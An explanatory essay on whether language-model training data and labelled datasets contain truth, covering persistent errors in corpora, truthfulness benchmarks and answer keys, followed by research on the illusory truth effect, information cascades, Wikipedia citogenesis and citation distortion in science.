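# Whether training data contain truth, and how repeated claims and labels come to be accepted as true

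## What would it mean for training data to contain truth?

A language model is a computer program that learns to produce text from a corpus, a body of text that people have already written. A modern corpus mixes web pages, scientific papers, laws, fiction and forum arguments. Other learning systems train on labelled datasets, in which a person or a program has assigned a category or verdict to each item. A corpus records what people asserted and a labelled dataset records what annotators chose, but nobody guarantees that the entries in either are true. People nevertheless ask these systems factual questions and often get correct answers. How the systems manage this, and when they fail, is partly an engineering question and partly an old question about testimony, since people also learn most of what they know from what others tell them.

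In *TruthfulQA*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) wrote 817 questions that some people answer falsely because of mistaken beliefs, such as the common belief that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis. They put the questions to several language models. OpenAI's GPT-3 answered that a person who cracks their knuckles a lot may develop arthritis, and the researchers scored this answer as false.

Suppose a reader has no joints to crack and no doctor to ask, only a hundred web pages about knuckle cracking. Ninety repeat the claim that it causes arthritis, and ten deny it. (These numbers are invented, and the real share of denials may be higher.) She could know that the writers disagree and which claim is more common. She might notice that several of the ten pages explain the noise by gas bubbles in the joint fluid, while most of the ninety mention a relative. That helps her only if she has reason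 to think that claims with explanations are more likely to be true than claims with family anecdotes, and that reason would have to come from more pages. She also can't tell whether the ninety writers looked at ninety pairs of hands or copied one magazine column.

### Occurring, marked, identifiable

Saying that training data "contain the truth" could mean that true sentences occur in the data, that something in the data marks those sentences as true, or that a learner could tell the true sentences from the false ones. People often shift between these meanings, though they are quite different.

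A corpus can contain true statements without helping anyone learn what is true. One made of every short English sentence together with its negation would contain nearly every short truth, but nobody could learn anything about the world from it. For well-known myths, a large corpus probably contains both sides. *Humans are more gullible than LLMs in believing common psychological myths* (2025) assumes that internet training data include both pages promoting such myths (for instance, that lie detectors reliably detect lying) and pages refuting them. On obscure matters, the truth may not appear at all. Gracia (2026), in *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*, looked for cases where an institution had published a text, found a mistake in it and issued a correction. In EurlexResources, a public training dataset of European Union law, he could test 2,082 such corrections, and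 in 1,989 cases (95.5%) the erroneous passage was still there. For example, the French text of one directive in the dataset requires records to be kept for at least one year, while the corrected text requires two. He also found 60 mistakes from Internet technical standards still present in a sample of FineWeb, a large collection of web pages. Only two of the 60 also appeared in corrected form on a page collected after somebody had reported the error.

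Training data can also mark claims as true or false, for example with a correction notice or a fact-checker's verdict. Such marks are often missing. Gracia estimates that peS2o, a corpus of scientific papers, includes about 12,200 papers that journals have since retracted, and for 79% of a sample of these, he found no mention of the retraction anywhere in the corpus. Even when a paper is marked as retracted, its results are not necessarily false. About 27% of the retraction notices he tallied cite errors or unreliable results, while others cite plagiarism or duplicate publication, and a plagiarised result can be correct. Marks are also text themselves, and anyone can write "this is a proven fact" above a falsehood, so a learner needs some reason to trust one kind of mark over another.

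In his most telling test, Gracia showed five language models the published and corrected versions of 59 passages, side by side, and asked which one applies. Without labels, they picked the corrected version 53% of the time, which is about chance. The four larger models mostly answered "B" whichever version was in that position. When each passage carried its date and the word "corrigendum" or "original text", those four picked the corrected version 99–100% of the time, and the smallest model did so 65% of the time. The larger models therefore needed the labels to identify the corrected version. Gracia admits that the labelled condition was very easy, and the labels were in the question rather than the training data, so the result leaves open what labelling a corpus would achieve. A single AI model also did nearly all the reading and judging in the study, with a law student checking a few examples.

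A learner can sometimes identify a truth that appears nowhere in its training data. Lin and colleagues report that GPT-3 gave the product of 1241 and 123 as 14,812, when it is 152,643. That exact calculation may be missing from GPT-3's corpus, but the corpus presumably held enough worked multiplication for a better learner to find the answer. For the question about knuckles, the learner has no such rule to apply, and has to weigh who wrote what, how the claims fit together and which writers depend on which others. Whether that can work even in principle depends on assumptions about how people err, and statisticians have a formal theory of the problem.

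Truths can also be easier to identify in a test than in the world. If the true answers in a test tend to open with "No" and to hedge, a learner can do well by picking whatever sounds cautious. *Judging by the Cover* (2026) is an attempt to remove such cues from truthfulness tests. In one of its examples, the false answer contains the "No", the negation and the hedge: "No, knuckle cracking does not typically pass without consequence to your joints." The true answer is a plain statement about harmless gas bubbles. A learner that had only learned to pick answers that sound like debunking would choose the false one.

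### True in what sense?

So far "true" has had its everyday meaning, which philosophers have developed into the correspondence theory. In the version given by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Truth* (2006), what people believe or say is true if it corresponds to the way things are. Bertrand Russell gave an example in 1912, in the chapter *Truth and Falsehood* (in the Standard Ebooks edition). The belief that Charles I died on the scaffold is true because of an event in 1649, and examining the belief itself, however vivid or careful it is, could not reveal that it is true. The same goes for sentences in a corpus. The claim about knuckles is true or false because of what happens in joints, and a corpus can contain only reports of that. Russell also warned against confusing the question of what truth is with the question of which beliefs are true. The correspondence theory answers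 only the first, so it gives the reader of the hundred pages no method for working out which claims are true.

A coherence theory makes it easier to find truth in a corpus, because it counts a claim as true if it fits a specified set of other claims, and a corpus is made of claims. But somebody has to specify the set. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Coherence Theory of Truth* illustrates the problem with the proposition that Jane Austen was hanged for murder, which coheres with some set of propositions. Defenders reply that only sets people believe are eligible. That may rescue the theory, but a corpus mixes belief with novels, jokes and advertising, and nobody has sorted them. According to *The Myth of the Coherence Theory of Truth*, none of the philosophers usually credited with the theory held it. Coherence can still serve as a test of truth, and Russell, a critic of the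 theory, allowed that it is often an important one once some truth is already known.

*The Pragmatic Theory of Truth* (2019), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains that the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce took truth to be the opinion that would survive if investigation went on indefinitely. The ninety-to-ten majority on the knuckle question would settle it under a cruder consensus theory, but not under Peirce's. A corpus records opinions partway through the investigation, and most of the people who wrote it were not investigating anything.

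Deflationists doubt that there is much to find out about truth in general. They hold that calling "snow is white" true is roughly the same as saying that snow is white. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deflationism About Truth* (1997) compares two truths, that Caracas is the capital of Venezuela and that the earth revolves around the sun. Political history explains the first and physics explains the second, and no shared explanation covers both. If deflationists are right, a learner should not expect to find a single ingredient that makes claims true. It might still find features that often accompany truth, such as careful sourcing, but the correlation can fail without warning.

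Experimenters rarely argue about what truth is. Lin and colleagues use a practical version of the correspondence theory. They count a claim as true if it describes the literal truth about the real world, so "Libras have friendly personalities" is false however many astrologers agree.

### How text becomes a model

Developers usually train a language model in stages. Pretraining is the first and by far the largest. The program reads the corpus in small pieces called tokens, each a word or part of a word, and at every position it assigns a probability to each token that might come next. The developers score these predictions by the cross-entropy loss:

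$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

Here *N* is the number of tokens, *x<sub>t</sub>* is the token that came at position *t*, and *θ* stands for the model's adjustable numbers, often billions of them. Suppose a page reads "if you crack your knuckles a lot, you may develop arthritis", and treat "arthritis" as one token. A model that gave "arthritis" a probability of 0.8 has a loss of 0.22 at that position (using natural logarithms). A model that gave it 0.1 has a loss of 2.30. Training adjusts *θ* a little at a time to lower the average loss. The formula depends on which token came next but not on whether the sentence was true, which is why the frequency of a claim can matter so much to what a model learns. Lin and colleagues call a false answer an imitative falsehood when the training text makes it likely. If they are right, GPT-3 gave its answer about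 knuckles because it had learned its corpus well, whereas its bad multiplication was a failure to learn from that corpus.

In post-training, developers adjust the model further, using example answers, human ratings or automatic checks. A program might check that a product comes out at 152,643, and arithmetic determines whether the answer passes. A rater might compare two answers about knuckles and prefer one, but that preference depends on what the rater thinks, and possibly on which answer was more pleasant to read.

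A rating of that kind is a label, which is a category, name or verdict that a person or program attaches to an item. *TruthEval* (2024), a dataset for testing models, holds 885 statements, including the myth that the Great Wall of China is the only human-made object visible from the Moon. Each statement has a category, a verdict and a source. Researchers call such verdicts ground truth, meaning the labels they treat as correct for training or scoring, whether or not they are correct. *TruthEval* acknowledges that some of its categories have no fixed definition. It mentions an argument that Santa Claus belongs under conspiracy theories because parents keep a false story going, though most people would classify him as fiction.

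Researchers can also examine a model's activations, the long lists of numbers it computes as it processes a sentence. A probe is a simple classifier trained to detect some property from these numbers. To build a probe for truth, a researcher might run a thousand statements labelled true or false through a model, record the activations, fit the classifier to half of them and test whether it sorts the other half correctly. If it does, the activations contain information that distinguishes the statements labelled true from those labelled false. That information could be about truth or about the cautious style of people who debunk false claims.

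"Model belief" is shorthand for a model's measured disposition to treat a claim as true, so its meaning depends on the measure. *Layer of Truth* (2025) defines belief as a preference between a verified answer and a plausible wrong one. For example, a test could check whether a model prefers Canberra or Sydney as the capital of Australia. Other researchers let the model answer freely, which can lead to different conclusions. When Gracia asked models his 59 questions without showing them any documents, 57% of the answers contained neither the erroneous version nor the corrected one. A forced choice between the two would have made many of those models' responses look like belief in one version or the other.

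### Where the answer key comes from

An experimenter has to test a model's answers against an answer key, because no experiment can compare them with the world directly. "The model was right 58% of the time" means that it agreed with the key 58% of the time, so it is worth asking who wrote the key used in any study.

Lin and colleagues wrote their own answer key, with a supporting source for each question. One outsider, choosing between a true and a false answer to each of 100 questions, disagreed with the key on 7%. A second outsider answered 250 questions with internet access, and Lin and colleagues marked 6% of those answers false. They suspect that some of the disagreements were mistakes by hurried outsiders, which is plausible, but anyone would be inclined to suspect this when others disagree with their key. An error rate of a few per cent hardly matters when comparing a model that scores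 58% with a person who scores 94%, but it matters a good deal when comparing models that score 93% and 95%.

Researchers also reuse answer keys. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) took about 75 misconceptions from TruthfulQA and about 50 from a podcast, along with any mistakes in them. The model GPT-4 then generated more from those examples, and one author checked the new ones with web search and GPT-4. The finished list includes "inflation is always bad", a judgment that is hard to label as simply true or false.

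Other researchers rely on an authority to determine what is true. *Layer of Truth* takes most of its facts from published norms of general knowledge. Gracia relies on the institution that issued the correction, and for a legal text, an official correction is close to being the fact itself. *Content Bias in Online Health Search*, a study of questions about medical treatments, took its correct answers from authoritative medical sources. Judged by those answers, the pages that a search engine had indexed showed significant bias before any ranking. Medical authorities do change their minds, so answers taken from them can become outdated.

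One way to avoid the problem is to invent the subject matter. *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks* (2026) uses 540 claims about entities that do not exist, and the researchers checked that the web pages they had collected never mention them. Nobody can dispute the answer key for such claims. The drawback is that a claim about a made-up band, for example, has no history of people repeating or denying it.

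In real text, even the measured amount of falsehood depends on who measures it. *CREPE* (2022) reports that over 25% of questions posted on a Reddit forum rest on a false presupposition, such as the idea that a moving fan generates heat. Another group had earlier estimated 10% for the same forum. Some of that gap may come from sampling, but much of it probably comes from differences in what each group counted as false.

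## Why do people believe what they have heard before?

Some of the false claims in web pages and datasets come from people who believe them. *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect* (Hassan and Barber, 2021) cites a survey in which 48% of teachers in Great Britain and 46% in the Netherlands believed that people use only ten per cent of their brains. They probably believed this partly because they had heard it many times. People tend to rate a statement as truer if they have encountered it before. Psychologists call this the illusory truth effect and have studied it for about fifty years.

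Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino (1977) ran the first experiment on this, reported in *Frequency and the conference of referential validity*. In three sessions, two weeks apart, people rated how certain they were that each of 60 statements about politics, sports, the arts and other subjects was true or false. The statements were plausible, but few college students would have known the answers. One true statement was that lithium is the lightest of all metals, and a false one was that the capybara is the largest marsupial (it is a rodent). Some statements appeared in every session, and the rest appeared only once. Over the sessions, participants became more confident that the repeated statements were true, whether or not they were, while ratings of the other statements stayed the same. The experiment gave participants no information about the repeated statements except that they had appeared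 before.

### How large the effect is

Dechêne, Stahl and colleagues (2010), in *The truth about the truth*, pooled the early experiments and distinguished two ways of measuring how repetition affects truth ratings. Researchers can compare a person's ratings of the same statement at the first and second encounters, or compare ratings of repeated and new statements in the same test. Across 51 studies, the first method gave an effect of 0.39 standard deviations (a measure of how widely ratings spread around their average) and the second gave 0.53. If ratings follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.53 means that a randomly chosen repeated statement gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen new one about 65% of the time, compared with 50% if repetition had no effect.

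The newest pooled estimate is lower. Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, combined 182 studies with 31,184 participants, using only the comparison between repeated and new statements. Small studies tended to report larger effects than big ones, as one would expect if researchers often leave small studies with disappointing results unpublished. After correcting for this, Ye and colleagues put the effect at 0.37, though they warn that the correction works less well when studies differ as much as these do. The effect was 0.41 for ordinary statements but only 0.17 for news headlines, perhaps because headlines make people more suspicious. Nearly all the research comes from Europe and North America.

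Most of these experiments repeated a statement once, whereas people may hear a popular myth dozens of times. Hassan and Barber therefore showed people trivia statements, such as the claim that a giraffe's pregnancy lasts 425 days, up to 9 times in one experiment and up to 27 times in another. The participants rated how interesting each statement was. A week later they rated the truth of these statements and some new ones, on a scale from 1 to 6. The average ratings were:

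| Times shown in the first session | 0 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 | 18 | 27 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment (51 people) | 3.76 | 4.27 | 4.51 | 4.49 | 4.49 | 4.69 | – | – |
| Second experiment (57 people) | 3.64 | 4.26 | – | – | – | 4.78 | 4.72 | 4.87 |

Encountering a statement for the second time made the most difference. For statements shown once in the first session, this second encounter was when people judged them. In the second experiment, one showing raised the average rating by 0.62, the next eight added 0.52 in total, and the last eighteen added 0.09.

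Hassan and Barber describe the curve as logarithmic, meaning that each doubling of the count adds about the same amount. (They added one to every count, since zero has no logarithm.) A logarithm fit better than a straight line, but the averages level off even faster than a logarithm would. The first showing doubled the adjusted count from one to two and raised the average by 0.62 points. Going from one showing to 27 is nearly four more doublings, which should have added about 2.4 points but added 0.61. A rise of 2.4 would also have taken the average past the top of the scale. The researchers used only true statements because they did not want to plant false beliefs, so applying the curve to falsehoods is an extrapolation. It is probably safe for obscure trivia, since Ye and colleagues found no significant difference between the effects for true and false statements.

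### When people know better

Someone who doesn't know how long giraffes are pregnant has little to go on except a sense of having seen the number before. But repetition can also affect belief when people know the answer. In *Knowledge does not protect against illusory truth* (2015), the psychologist Lisa Fazio and her colleagues estimated what participants knew from published norms and from a quiz after the experiment. Repetition raised belief even in statements that contradicted what participants knew, such as the claim that the leopard is the fastest land animal. The researchers called this knowledge neglect.

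They also asked how knowledge and fluency, the ease with which a person processes a statement, combine to produce an answer. Suppose a woman reads the sentence about the leopard. She might search her memory first. With probability *K* she remembers the cheetah and answers "false". If she finds nothing, there is a probability *F* that she answers "true" because the sentence reads easily, and otherwise she guesses "true" with probability *G*. Her chance of wrongly answering "true" is then:

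$$P_{\text{knowledge first}} = (1-K)\,[F + (1-F)G]$$

Alternatively, ease might come first, so that she searches her memory only when the sentence does not read easily:

$$P_{\text{fluency first}} = F + (1-F)(1-K)G$$

The two models differ most when knowledge is strong. If *K* = 0.9, *G* = 0.5, and repetition raises *F* from 0.1 to 0.2, her chance of error rises from 5.5% to 6% in the knowledge-first model and from 14.5% to 24% in the fluency-first model. The fluency-first model fitted the 2015 data better, and the researchers concluded that people sometimes rely on fluency even when they know the relevant facts.

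Shechter and Klauer (2025), in *Rethinking Knowledge's Impact on the Illusory Truth Effect*, argue that those data could not distinguish the two models. In the original knowledge-first model, answering from ease and guessing "true" had the same consequences, so no amount of data could separate them. The model also assumed that people use knowledge equally well on true and false statements, but Shechter and Klauer think it is easier to confirm a sentence that matches a memory than to notice that one conflicts with it, which seems right. They revised the models and fitted them to seven existing datasets, and neither fit clearly better. They also point out that the 2015 norms counted a falsehood as "known" if as few as 60% of an earlier group had answered it correctly, so many participants may not have known it was false.

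They then ran an experiment that included falsehoods almost everybody would recognise as false. The 198 participants rated 60 statements for interest, then judged 120 as true or false. Repetition raised belief by 0.37 standard deviations for true statements, 0.25 for plausible falsehoods and 0.17 for implausible ones. The knowledge-first model fitted these results. The fluency-first model did not, even when the researchers allowed implausible statements to have a different level of ease and a different boost from repetition.

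Their second experiment is harder to interpret. Before each statement, 126 people read either a useful hint or an irrelevant one. One useful hint, given before the claim that a helicopter is an aeroplane without an engine, was that helicopters need fuel while gliders do not. Useful hints made people much more accurate but did not change the size of the repetition effect. The knowledge-first model again did better than its rival but still did not fit the data properly. Repetition also raised belief in true statements more than in false ones, although both models predict the opposite. Shechter and Klauer give good reasons to doubt that ease overrides firm knowledge, but their model does not yet explain how the two combine.

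### Why the end of a scale can hide an effect

Repetition may also appear to have only a small effect on belief in absurd statements because of how researchers measure belief. Fazio, Rand and Pennycook (2019) argue this in *Repetition increases perceived truth equally for plausible and implausible statements*, using a simulation and a preregistered experiment. In the experiment, repetition raised belief at every level of plausibility, but most for ambiguous statements. They attribute this difference to the measurement, not to a mental process that protects people from absurd claims.

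Repetition could make every statement feel equally more true and still appear to affect only ambiguous ones. Suppose the feeling of truth that a statement produces varies from person to person along a bell curve, and people answer "true" when the feeling passes some threshold. Suppose also that repetition strengthens the feeling by half a standard deviation for every statement. For an ambiguous statement whose average is right at the threshold, the share of people answering "true" rises from 50% to 69%. For a statement whose average is three standard deviations below, such as the claim that the earth is a perfect square, the share rises from 0.13% to 0.62%, and an experimenter would need a very large sample to detect the change. Ratings from 1 to 6 can also hide the effect, because a person who becomes slightly less sure that the earth isn't square will still choose 1.

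*Modeling the Link between the Plausibility of Statements and the Illusory Truth Effect* (Aktepe and Heck, 2024) presents a formal version of this idea and tests it on data from two earlier studies. The results varied between the studies, but a constant boost on a hidden scale could explain why repetition seemed to have a smaller effect on implausible statements. It might also explain Shechter and Klauer's first experiment, since neither model they compared works this way.

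Fazio, Rand and Pennycook also claim that enough repetition will make even highly implausible statements more plausible. The effect could be real but too small to matter much. If repetition raised the plausibility of the claim that the earth is square by one standard deviation, about 2% of people would answer "true", and Hassan and Barber's curve suggests that further repetitions soon add little. But a modest boost can do more for most consequential falsehoods, because they are more believable to begin with.

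### What repetition changes in the mind

The most common explanation is fluency. A person can read a statement more easily the second time. She notices the ease but not its source, and takes it as a sign of truth because, in her experience, statements that were easy to process have more often been true. If this is right, ease should raise belief even without repetition. Hassan and Barber cite experiments in which people rated statements as truer when the font was easier to read or the speaker easier to understand. It should also be possible to teach people the opposite association. Ye and colleagues cite research in which people came to associate ease with falsehood, and repetition then lowered their truth ratings. That reversal would be hard to explain by stronger memories alone.

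People may also recognise a statement and reason that, because they have heard it before, it probably has some truth in it. This familiarity involves a conscious memory, whereas fluency can work without one. Unkelbach and Stahl (2009), in *A multinomial modeling approach to dissociate different components of the truth effect*, treat the two as separate sources of the effect. One way to separate them is to tell people that every statement on the first list was false. Anyone who remembers seeing a statement there should then reject it, while someone who only finds it easy to read might still accept it. The separation is imperfect because the instruction can also change how people interpret that ease.

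Another theory is that a statement seems truer when the links between the memories it activates fit together. A statement about giraffes and pregnancy activates what a person already remembers about both, and repetition strengthens the links between those memories. This theory predicts that a paraphrase should increase belief about as much as an exact repetition. Ye and colleagues found no significant difference between the two, though only 16 of their 366 measurements involved paraphrases. The theory also predicts that repetition should do little for a claim that clashes with everything a person remembers. The smaller effects for absurd statements fit this prediction, but the hidden scale could also explain them. The theory is compatible with fluency, since well-linked memories may make a repeated statement easy to process.

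Finally, people may remember a claim but forget where it came from. Somebody who read about giant marsupial capybaras in a list of dubious trivia might later remember the capybaras but not the list. If forgetting were the main cause, the effect should start weak and grow as people forget the source, but Ye and colleagues found an average effect of 0.46 when the test came immediately and 0.25 when it came more than a week later. The studies in these groups differed in other ways, so the decline may not be real, but repetition clearly affects people before they have had time to forget the source.

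Forgetting may still explain why people come to believe a discredited claim again. Some experiments suggest that knowing a source is unreliable helps people only if they remember it when they judge the claim. People also misremember repeated information as something they knew before the experiment, according to research in the journal *Cognition* described in The Debrief's *Repetition Creates False Memories*. Someone who makes this mistake has no reason to check where the claim came from.

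Fluency is the best supported of these explanations because it accounts for the effects of fonts and for the reversal. The theory of linked memories plausibly explains where some of that fluency comes from.

### When repetition is a reasonable guide

In a laboratory, relying on repetition is a mistake, because the experimenter decides which statements to repeat without regard to whether they are true. Outside it, having met a claim before can be evidence. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability:

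$$\frac{P(\text{true}\mid\text{met before})}{P(\text{false}\mid\text{met before})} = \frac{P(\text{true})}{P(\text{false})} \times \frac{P(\text{met before}\mid\text{true})}{P(\text{met before}\mid\text{false})}$$

Suppose a person has heard 60% of the true claims on some subject and 30% of the false ones (these numbers are invented). If she would otherwise have given a claim even odds of being true, recognising it should raise the odds to two to one. Relying on recognition takes almost no effort, and she may not be able to check the claim herself.

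There are decent reasons to think that true claims are often repeated more than false ones. People who look up the length of a giraffe's pregnancy will repeat the same figure, because only one is correct, while careless people will give many different figures. Bell, Nadarevic and colleagues (2025) note in *The illusory-truth effect and its absence under accuracy-focused processing are robust* that we generally expect relatives, friends and colleagues to tell us the truth, and that relying on earlier exposure to a claim may work well among such people.

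Even if her friends are mostly honest, however, hearing a claim again should make her more confident only if they are more likely to repeat a true claim than a false one. If 90% of what they tell her is true, but they repeat each false claim as often as each true one, then the last fraction in the formula equals one. She should be 90% confident in anything they say, however often they repeat it.

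That condition fails when people who are wrong all make the same mistake, such as believing that humans use only ten per cent of their brains. It also fails when writers copy one another, as the ninety writers on knuckle cracking may have done, or when somebody pays for the repetition. An advertiser repeats a claim about shampoo because repetition sells shampoo, whether or not the claim is true.

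People sometimes notice repetition and become suspicious. Hassan and Barber describe an experiment by Koch and Zerback, who gave participants a newspaper interview with the founder of a microcredit system. The claim that microcredits had reduced poverty appeared in it one, three, five or seven times. Repetition made the claim more believable in itself, but it also made readers suspect that someone was trying to persuade them. They therefore trusted the speaker less, which lowered their belief in the claim.

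Bell and colleagues tested whether people rely less on familiarity when they know that they are surrounded by advertising. In their first experiment, 527 people read 60 claims about products with invented brand names. Labels identified most of the claims as either advertising or the results of scientific studies. For one group, 20% of the claims were advertising and 60% came from studies, and for the other group the proportions were reversed. After about a minute of arithmetic, everyone rated the truth of those 60 claims and 60 new ones. Repetition raised belief in both groups, and the share of advertising made no difference, even though the second group had good reason to give less weight to having seen a claim before. In earlier research with the same proportions, people who had seen mostly advertising were more likely to guess that a claim came from an advertisement, which shows that people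 do notice the proportions. They apparently don't use that knowledge when they judge whether a claim is true.

### Judging accuracy at the first encounter

In Bell and colleagues' second experiment, participants judged whether each claim was true when they first saw it, instead of just reading it. Later, they rated repeated and new claims as equally true, again regardless of how much advertising they had seen.

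A common explanation is that judging a statement brings relevant knowledge to mind, so people rely less on how easy the statement is to process. That can't fully explain the result here, because nobody knew anything about the invented brands. Participants may have remembered their earlier judgments, or the task may have made them more critical in general. They didn't necessarily get better at telling true claims from false ones, since they had no way to check what a made-up food supplement does for the nervous system. But they stopped treating repetition as evidence, which is an improvement when repetition carries no information.

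In the studies that Ye and colleagues pooled, repetition had an average effect of 0.10 on judged truth when people also judged truth at the first encounter, with an uncertainty range that includes zero. The average effect was 0.42 when people first did an unrelated task instead, such as rating how interesting the statements were. General warnings that some statements might be false made no detectable difference. When particular statements were marked as false, people on average rated them as less true than new ones. Feedback and information about an unreliable source seemed to work better than simple labels, though only a few studies tested each.

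The protection that comes from judging accuracy does not seem to last. Ye and colleagues report that it appears mainly when the test follows soon after the first encounter, and that it fades after about two days. This would explain why repetition still raised participants' ratings after two weeks in the original experiment, even though Hasher and colleagues had asked them to judge the truth of every statement from the first session onwards.

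## How does a claim or a name become established in a community?

People often repeat things that they have no way of checking. One example is a name for an effect of rhyme. According to SciTechDaily's *The Rhyme-as-Reason Effect* (2022), the psychologists Matthew McGlone and Jessica Tofighbakhsh found in 1999 that people judge rhyming sayings to be more accurate than sayings with the same meaning that don't rhyme. "What sobriety conceals, alcohol reveals", for instance, seems truer than "What sobriety conceals, alcohol unmasks". Psychologists call this the rhyme-as-reason effect. Some writers also call it the Eaton–Rosen phenomenon, although it is unclear who Eaton and Rosen were, or whether they existed.

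### The Eaton–Rosen phenomenon

In July 2013, an anonymous user added the name to Wikipedia's article on the effect without giving a source. A February 2024 copy of that article, *Rhyme-as-reason effect*, still has the name in its opening sentence. Colby College's psychology blog post *Rhyming for a Reason* uses the variant "Eaton-Rosen Effect". Sutton (2023), an emeritus professor of psychology, also gives the name on his website. The only reference he lists is McGlone and Tofighbakhsh (2000), which he quotes on why rhymes seem true, but a reader could easily assume that the name also comes from that paper.

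Someone who wondered whether the name was genuine could therefore find an encyclopedia, a college and a professor using it. If the college blogger and the professor both took it from Wikipedia, all three uses come from one anonymous edit. That is only a plausible guess, because neither of them says where the name came from. The edit history shows only when the name entered Wikipedia, and somebody may have used it elsewhere earlier. SciTechDaily says only that it "seems to originate" with the anonymous user.

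The history of the "Brazilian aardvark" is better documented. Why Evolution Is True's *Wikipedia is an error multiplier* (2014) reproduces an account of how a person named Breves added this name to Wikipedia's article on the coati, a relative of the raccoon, in July 2008. A web search found no earlier use. The *Independent*, the *Daily Mail* and a book published by the University of Chicago then repeated the name. Eventually the Wikipedia article cited a 2010 *Telegraph* article as evidence for a name that had begun on Wikipedia.

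Deleting a claim does not always stop this. Wikipedia's *List of citogenesis incidents*, which collects such circles, includes a false story that the comedian Dave Gorman had hitch-hiked around the Pacific Rim. After somebody deleted the story from his article, it reappeared with a citation to a newspaper that had published it in the meantime.

Names are unusual because repetition can make some claims about them true. If enough people call the coati a Brazilian aardvark, it is correct to say that people call it that. Likewise, Sutton was right that the rhyme effect is "also called" the Eaton–Rosen phenomenon, since he and others do call it that. But repetition cannot make it true that people named Eaton and Rosen discovered the effect.

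### Information cascades

A community can settle on a falsehood even when its members copy each other for sensible reasons. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) describes how this can happen through an informational cascade, which begins when a person does best by following the people who acted before her, whatever her own information suggests.

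Suppose farmers decide one after another whether to plant a new seed, which is equally likely to be good or bad. Each farmer runs a private trial that gives the right answer 75% of the time. She can see earlier farmers' decisions but not their trial results. Suppose the seed is in fact bad.

The first farmer has an unlucky trial that makes the seed look good, so she plants it. The second farmer can work out what her trial showed. If his own trial also looks good, he plants. If it looks bad, the two trials cancel out and he flips a coin. Suppose he plants.

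The third farmer's trial correctly suggests that the seed is bad. She knows that the first farmer's trial looked good, and that the second farmer either had a good-looking trial or had a bad-looking one and flipped a coin. Before she considers her own trial, her odds that the seed is good are:

$$\frac{P(\text{good}\mid\text{two planted})}{P(\text{bad}\mid\text{two planted})} = \frac{0.75\,(0.75 + 0.25/2)}{0.25\,(0.25 + 0.75/2)} = 4.2$$

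The third farmer's trial looks bad, which is three times as likely if the seed is bad, so her odds that the seed is good fall from 4.2 to one to 1.4 to one. She still plants it. She would have planted it whatever her trial had shown, so the fourth farmer learns nothing from her decision. He starts from the same odds of 4.2 to one and also plants, as does everyone after him. The thousandth farmer sees 999 planted fields but learns no more from them than he would from the first two.

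If the first two farmers had made different decisions, the third would have been in the same position as the first. Pairs of farmers rarely keep disagreeing like this for long. Bikhchandani and colleagues calculate that even when private signals are barely better than coin flips, the chance of having no cascade after ten people is below 0.1%. With signals that are right 75% of the time, the cascade is correct with probability 0.81. If the farmers could see one another's trial results, a thousand of them would almost certainly get the right answer.

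Such cascades are fragile. Once one has started, a public report slightly less reliable than a single private trial is enough to make the next farmer rely on her own trial again. If an average of one public signal as reliable as a private trial comes out per thousand people, the chance of ending in the correct cascade rises from 0.81 to 0.86. With ten per thousand, it rises to 0.98. Bikhchandani and colleagues mention a possible example from a village in New Mexico, where the share of 84 growers planting a hybrid corn rose from zero in 1945 to 60% in 1947, then fell to 3% in 1949 after the villagers decided that it tasted worse than the old kind.

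This fragility depends on people knowing that most of the others are copying. A farmer who counted ten planted fields as ten good trials would put the odds that the seed is good at about 59,000 to one (three multiplied by itself ten times), and one bad report would hardly change his mind. People who find a name in several places may well make this mistake, since writers who copy rarely say so. Their community would be no more likely to reach a wrong conclusion than the one in the model, but it would be much harder to correct.

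### How citations can turn a hypothesis into a fact

The farmers went wrong because they could see one another's decisions but not the evidence behind them. Scientists publish their evidence and cite one another's, which ought to prevent this mistake. *How citation distortions create unfounded authority* (Greenberg, 2009) examines a case in which it apparently did not. The claim was that β amyloid, a protein that accumulates in the brain in Alzheimer's disease, is also produced by muscle fibres and injures them in the muscle disease inclusion body myositis. Greenberg, a neurologist, collected all the English-language papers in PubMed that addressed this claim up to October 2007, and found 242, with 675 citations between them on this point.

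The pattern of citations suggested that four papers with supportive data had become authorities. All four came from one laboratory, and two of them probably reported mostly the same data. Six other papers contained data that weakened or contradicted the claim. In three of these, independent laboratories examined 35 patients in total. They found no affected muscle fibres in 28 patients and five or fewer in each of the other seven, although a typical biopsy section contains thousands of fibres. The four supportive papers still received 94% of the 214 citations to these ten papers.

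Greenberg calls this citation bias. Loyalty to one laboratory does not fully explain it, because two of the six neglected papers came from the same laboratory as the four famous ones. Nobody published a rebuttal of the critical data.

He also found what he calls citation diversion, in which authors cite a paper but change its meaning. One study found neither β amyloid nor the protein it is made from in three of five patients, and found them in only a few fibres in the other two. Three later papers cited this study as confirming the claim.

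Most of the growth in support came from papers that offered no data on the claim, a pattern Greenberg calls amplification. Between 1996 and 2007, supportive citations grew sevenfold, to 636, while critical citations reached only 21. He also counted citation paths, the chains of citations that lead from one paper to another. Supportive paths grew 777-fold, to 220,553, and 95% of them ran through four review articles by a single research group. The path count exaggerates the growth, because a new paper that cites a review adds a path for every chain that already starts there, so the sevenfold rise in citations is probably a fairer measure.

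Finally, some authors stated as fact things that nobody had shown, which Greenberg calls invention. One paper had suggested that β amyloid might appear early in the disease, and a later paper cited it when stating that β amyloid does appear before other damage. Authors supported this idea about timing with 37 citations, but nine were to papers that didn't discuss timing. Seven papers also cited abstracts as though they were full papers, 17 times in all, so readers could not check the methods behind those claims.

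To see how much citation bias mattered, Greenberg simulated a network in which every supportive statement also acknowledged the findings against the claim that were available at the time. Five of the six neglected papers also became authorities. This suggests that biased citation was enough to make a disputed claim look settled, though it doesn't show that the claim is false. Greenberg chose the case himself, so the study doesn't show how common the problem is. He also classified the citations himself, with a colleague checking 17% of the papers.

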